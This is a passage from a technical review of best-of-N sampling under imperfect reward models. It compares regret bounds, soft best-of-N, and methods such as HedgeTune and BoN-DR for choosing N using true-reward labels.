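Sriraman and Block remove the decline with a small change to best-of-N. The developer draws N responses, keeps the N/M (rounded up) with the highest proxy reward, and returns one of them at random. For N up to M, this is ordinary best-of-N. As N grows, the output approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the reference distribution, the same policy that the rewind-and-repeat rule samples from. That policy has the highest proxy win rate of any policy that makes no response more than M times as likely as it is under the reference distribution.

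Up to constants, the regret is at most

E_M + Mη + 1/N

N now appears only in a term that shrinks as N grows, and M alone controls how much the developer trusts the proxy. In the worked case with M = 5 and large N, the guaranteed true win rate is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, higher than best-of-N's 0.737. With the faulty proxy in the table, the true win rate is 0.868 at M = 7 and 0.859 at M = 10, compared with a peak of 0.823 for best-of-N. This advantage depends on where the errors are. Sriraman and Block say that their method performs similarly to best-of-N except where best-of-N's true win rate declines. Because M also needs tuning, they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where that decline does not matter.

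They also prove that the chi-squared policy's win-rate regret can exceed the top-fraction policy's by any factor, even with the best β. This is because the chi-squared policy depends on the size of the proxy rewards, and a small pairwise error does not constrain that size.

### Why the two results are compatible

The theorems do not contradict each other, because they hold different things fixed.

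| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error | Mean squared error | Pairwise error |
| Target | Expected true reward | True win rate against π_ref |
| Limit on π* | Average probability ratio, C | Probability beyond a ratio of M, E_M |
| Best-of-N with a well-chosen N | Can be suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithm |

The difference in targets matters most when rare responses are exceptionally good. Suppose ordinary responses have true rewards between 0 and 0.1, but one in 1,000 has a reward of 1. A policy that returns the top tenth at random has a win rate of 0.95 and an average reward of about 0.1. A policy that returns only the exceptional responses raises the win rate by 0.05 and the average reward by 0.9. Sriraman and Block explain that the lower bounds for expected reward rely on such rare, high-value responses, which hardly affect the win rate. The win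 rate may be the better target for drafting emails, but expected reward is the better target for drug discovery, where one outstanding candidate is worth more than many slightly better ones.

The disagreement disappears for binary rewards. If a fraction p of responses is correct, the natural comparison policy returns only correct responses, in their original proportions. This multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1/p, so C and C_∞ are equal and, by the stronger theorem of Huang and colleagues, tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithm. The two targets also agree, because a policy's win rate is a constant plus half its accuracy.

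The proxy has to be binary too. Two correct responses tie under the true reward, as do two incorrect ones, but a learned reward model gives almost every response a different score. Each tied pair that the model scores differently adds ½ to the pairwise error. At least half of all pairs tie under the true reward, so η is at least 0.25 even if the model scores every correct response above every incorrect one. Sriraman and Block's bound then guarantees nothing, although best-of-N with this proxy is as good as with a perfect verifier.

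A developer cannot choose N from either framework alone, because both formulas require a property of π*, a hypothetical policy that nobody can sample from, and the reward error on the prompt in question. Estimating that error takes true rewards or true comparisons, and a small labelled sample can easily miss the error. If one response in 600 is faulty, as in the construction above with N = 600, a sample of 100 labelled responses contains no faulty ones 85 per cent of the time. The settings β and M depend on the same unknown quantities.

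### Regret of soft best-of-N

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret of soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with weight exp(r̂/λ). They first convert both rewards to ranks, so that each is uniform between 0 and 1 under π_ref. The average true reward is then the win rate, as in Sriraman and Block's analysis, but the error measure is closer to that of Huang and colleagues:

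ε_λ = λ log E_ref[exp((r* − r̂)²/λ)]

When the temperature λ is high, ε_λ is the mean squared error. As λ tends to zero and the method becomes best-of-N, ε_λ tends to the largest squared error on any response. For example, if the proxy has an error close to 1 on one response in 10,000 and is exact on the rest, the mean squared error is 0.0001, but ε_λ is about 0.12 at λ = 0.1.

The comparison policy always returns a response with the highest true reward, and the analysis uses the coverage of tilted policies. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* shows that this coverage approaches one over the reference probability of the top-scoring responses as λ → 0. For long text this limit can be extremely large, so any bound that grows with the coverage can be very weak for ordinary best-of-N.

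Aminian and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from π_ref is at most

log{N / [1 + (N − 1) exp(−1/λ)]}

This bound never exceeds 1/λ, however large N is. At N = 100 and λ = 0.5 it is 1.94 nats, compared with 3.6 nats from the usual formula for best-of-100. The expression inside the logarithm also caps the factor by which soft best-of-N can multiply any probability, since every candidate's weight lies between 1 and exp(1/λ).

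With uniform proxy rewards and many samples, the actual cap is far lower. At λ = 0.2, the limiting policy multiplies no probability by more than 5.03, and its coverage is 2.5. The inequality from Huang and colleagues' analysis then limits the average error to 1.6ε, compared with 22ε for best-of-1,000. However, the average proxy reward is also lower, at 0.81 instead of 0.999.

Aminian and colleagues identify cases in which their regret bound for soft best-of-N is smaller than their bound for best-of-N, and conclude that smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor. A smaller upper bound does not prove smaller regret, so this conclusion also depends on their experiments, which support it.

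### Tuning N with true scores

Instead of relying on a worst-case bound, a developer can measure the true reward on a calibration set and choose N from that. HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, takes responses with both a proxy and a true score and converts the proxy scores to ranks. It then looks for the N at which the average true reward stops rising. With Q(u) as the average true reward at proxy rank u, the derivative of ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du with respect to N is zero when

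∫₀¹ Q(u) u^(N−1) (1 + N log u) du = 0

The factor 1 + N log u is positive for ranks above exp(−1/N). At N = 10 these are the top 9.5 per cent, so increasing N further helps if the weighted true rewards in this group exceed those below it. For the faulty proxy in the worked case, the solution is N ≈ 9.4, which rounds to the best value in the table. HedgeTune solves similar equations for the temperature of soft best-of-N and the mean of Best-of-Poisson.

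Khalaf and colleagues state that the average true reward has at most one turning point whenever the true reward is bounded, which would make the solution unique, but this is too strong. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.99 or above 0.9999, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-N is then 0.93 at N = 6, drops to 0.05 around N = 460 and rises to 0.99 at N = 50,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues' result implies that the average has no more turning points than Q. If Q has several, the equation can have several solutions, and one of them may be the worst N instead of the best.

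In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy rose within the top few per cent. Even when this affected only the top 5 per cent, the average true reward was 10 per cent higher with soft best-of-N at a tuned temperature than with best-of-N, from about N = 50 onwards.

A more realistic test treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in true reward when overoptimisation occurred, and ordinary sampling was best when the proxy was always at odds with the true reward. The test used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million responses with both proxy and true scores. Collecting that many true scores is feasible with a stronger model but not with human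 raters.

### Tuning N with one label per prompt

The method in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang et al., October 2026) needs far fewer labels. For each prompt, it uses the true reward (such as a logged user rating) of a single response from the reference model. It also draws a pool of unlabelled responses to the same prompt and scores them with the proxy.

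The method reweights the labelled responses to resemble the output of best-of-N. The correct weight is π_N/π_ref, which the formula for the best-of-N distribution turns into a function of rank:

w_N(y) = [F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N] / [F(y) − F⁻(y)]

The developer can estimate F and F⁻ from the pool, so they don't need the model's probabilities. At N = 10, a labelled response at rank 0.95 has a weight of about 6.3, and one at the median has a weight of about 0.02.

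To reduce noise, the estimator, called BoN-DR, adds a prediction μ̂ of the true reward. For each prompt it calculates

(average of μ̂ over best-of-N winners in the pool) + w_N(y) × (true reward of y − μ̂(y))

and averages the results over all prompts. If μ̂ is wrong, the second term corrects the bias on average, and if μ̂ is accurate, that term is small. One pool with at least N − 1 extra responses per prompt serves for every smaller N as well.

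Precision drops quickly as N grows, because a few top-ranked labels carry most of the weight. If ranks are continuous, a plain weighted average of n labels is about as precise as an equally weighted average of n(2N − 1)/N² labels. With 1,319 labels, that is about 309 at N = 8 and 10 at N = 256. In a synthetic test by Schweisthal and colleagues with 4,096 labels and rewards of 0 or 1, the 95 per cent confidence intervals of BoN-DR averaged 0.052 in width at N = 8 and 0.455 at N = 256. The BoN-DR estimates remained almost unbiased, whereas relying on a faulty μ̂ alone gave a bias of 0.369 at N = 256.

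The GSM8K results show why the proxy score cannot be used to choose N. The researchers generated 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems with three small language models, Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B. They selected answers with OASST-RM-2.1, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. The average score of the selected answer kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Drawing the accuracy curves for all three models required checking about 2 million answers, which is practical for arithmetic but not for tasks that need human judgement. BoN-DR closely estimated these curves from one checked answer per problem. At N = 256, its confidence intervals were 1.7 to 5.5 times narrower than those from reweighting alone.

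Schweisthal and colleagues propose two rules for choosing N from such estimates. Value Maximization takes the N with the highest estimated true reward. Safe Improvement takes the N with the highest lower confidence limit on the improvement over ordinary sampling, and uses N = 1 if no limit is positive. The limits hold for all candidate values of N at once, which matters because the developer chooses among them using the same data. As the number of labelled prompts grows, the chance that Safe Improvement chooses an N worse than ordinary sampling falls to or below a level the developer sets, such as 5 per cent.

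In tests with Qwen3.5-4B and OASST-RM-2.1, always using N = 256 often gave lower accuracy than a single sample, as did choosing N from predicted rewards alone. The two proposed rules, Safe Improvement and Value Maximization, did much better, and Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices.

| Method | Labelled data for choosing N |
|---|---|
| HedgeTune | True scores for many responses, covering all proxy ranks |
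| BoN-DR | One true reward per prompt, plus unlabelled responses with proxy scores |

The guarantee of Safe Improvement holds on average over prompts, with the same N used for all of them. That N can still be too large for prompts on which the reward model is unusually poor.
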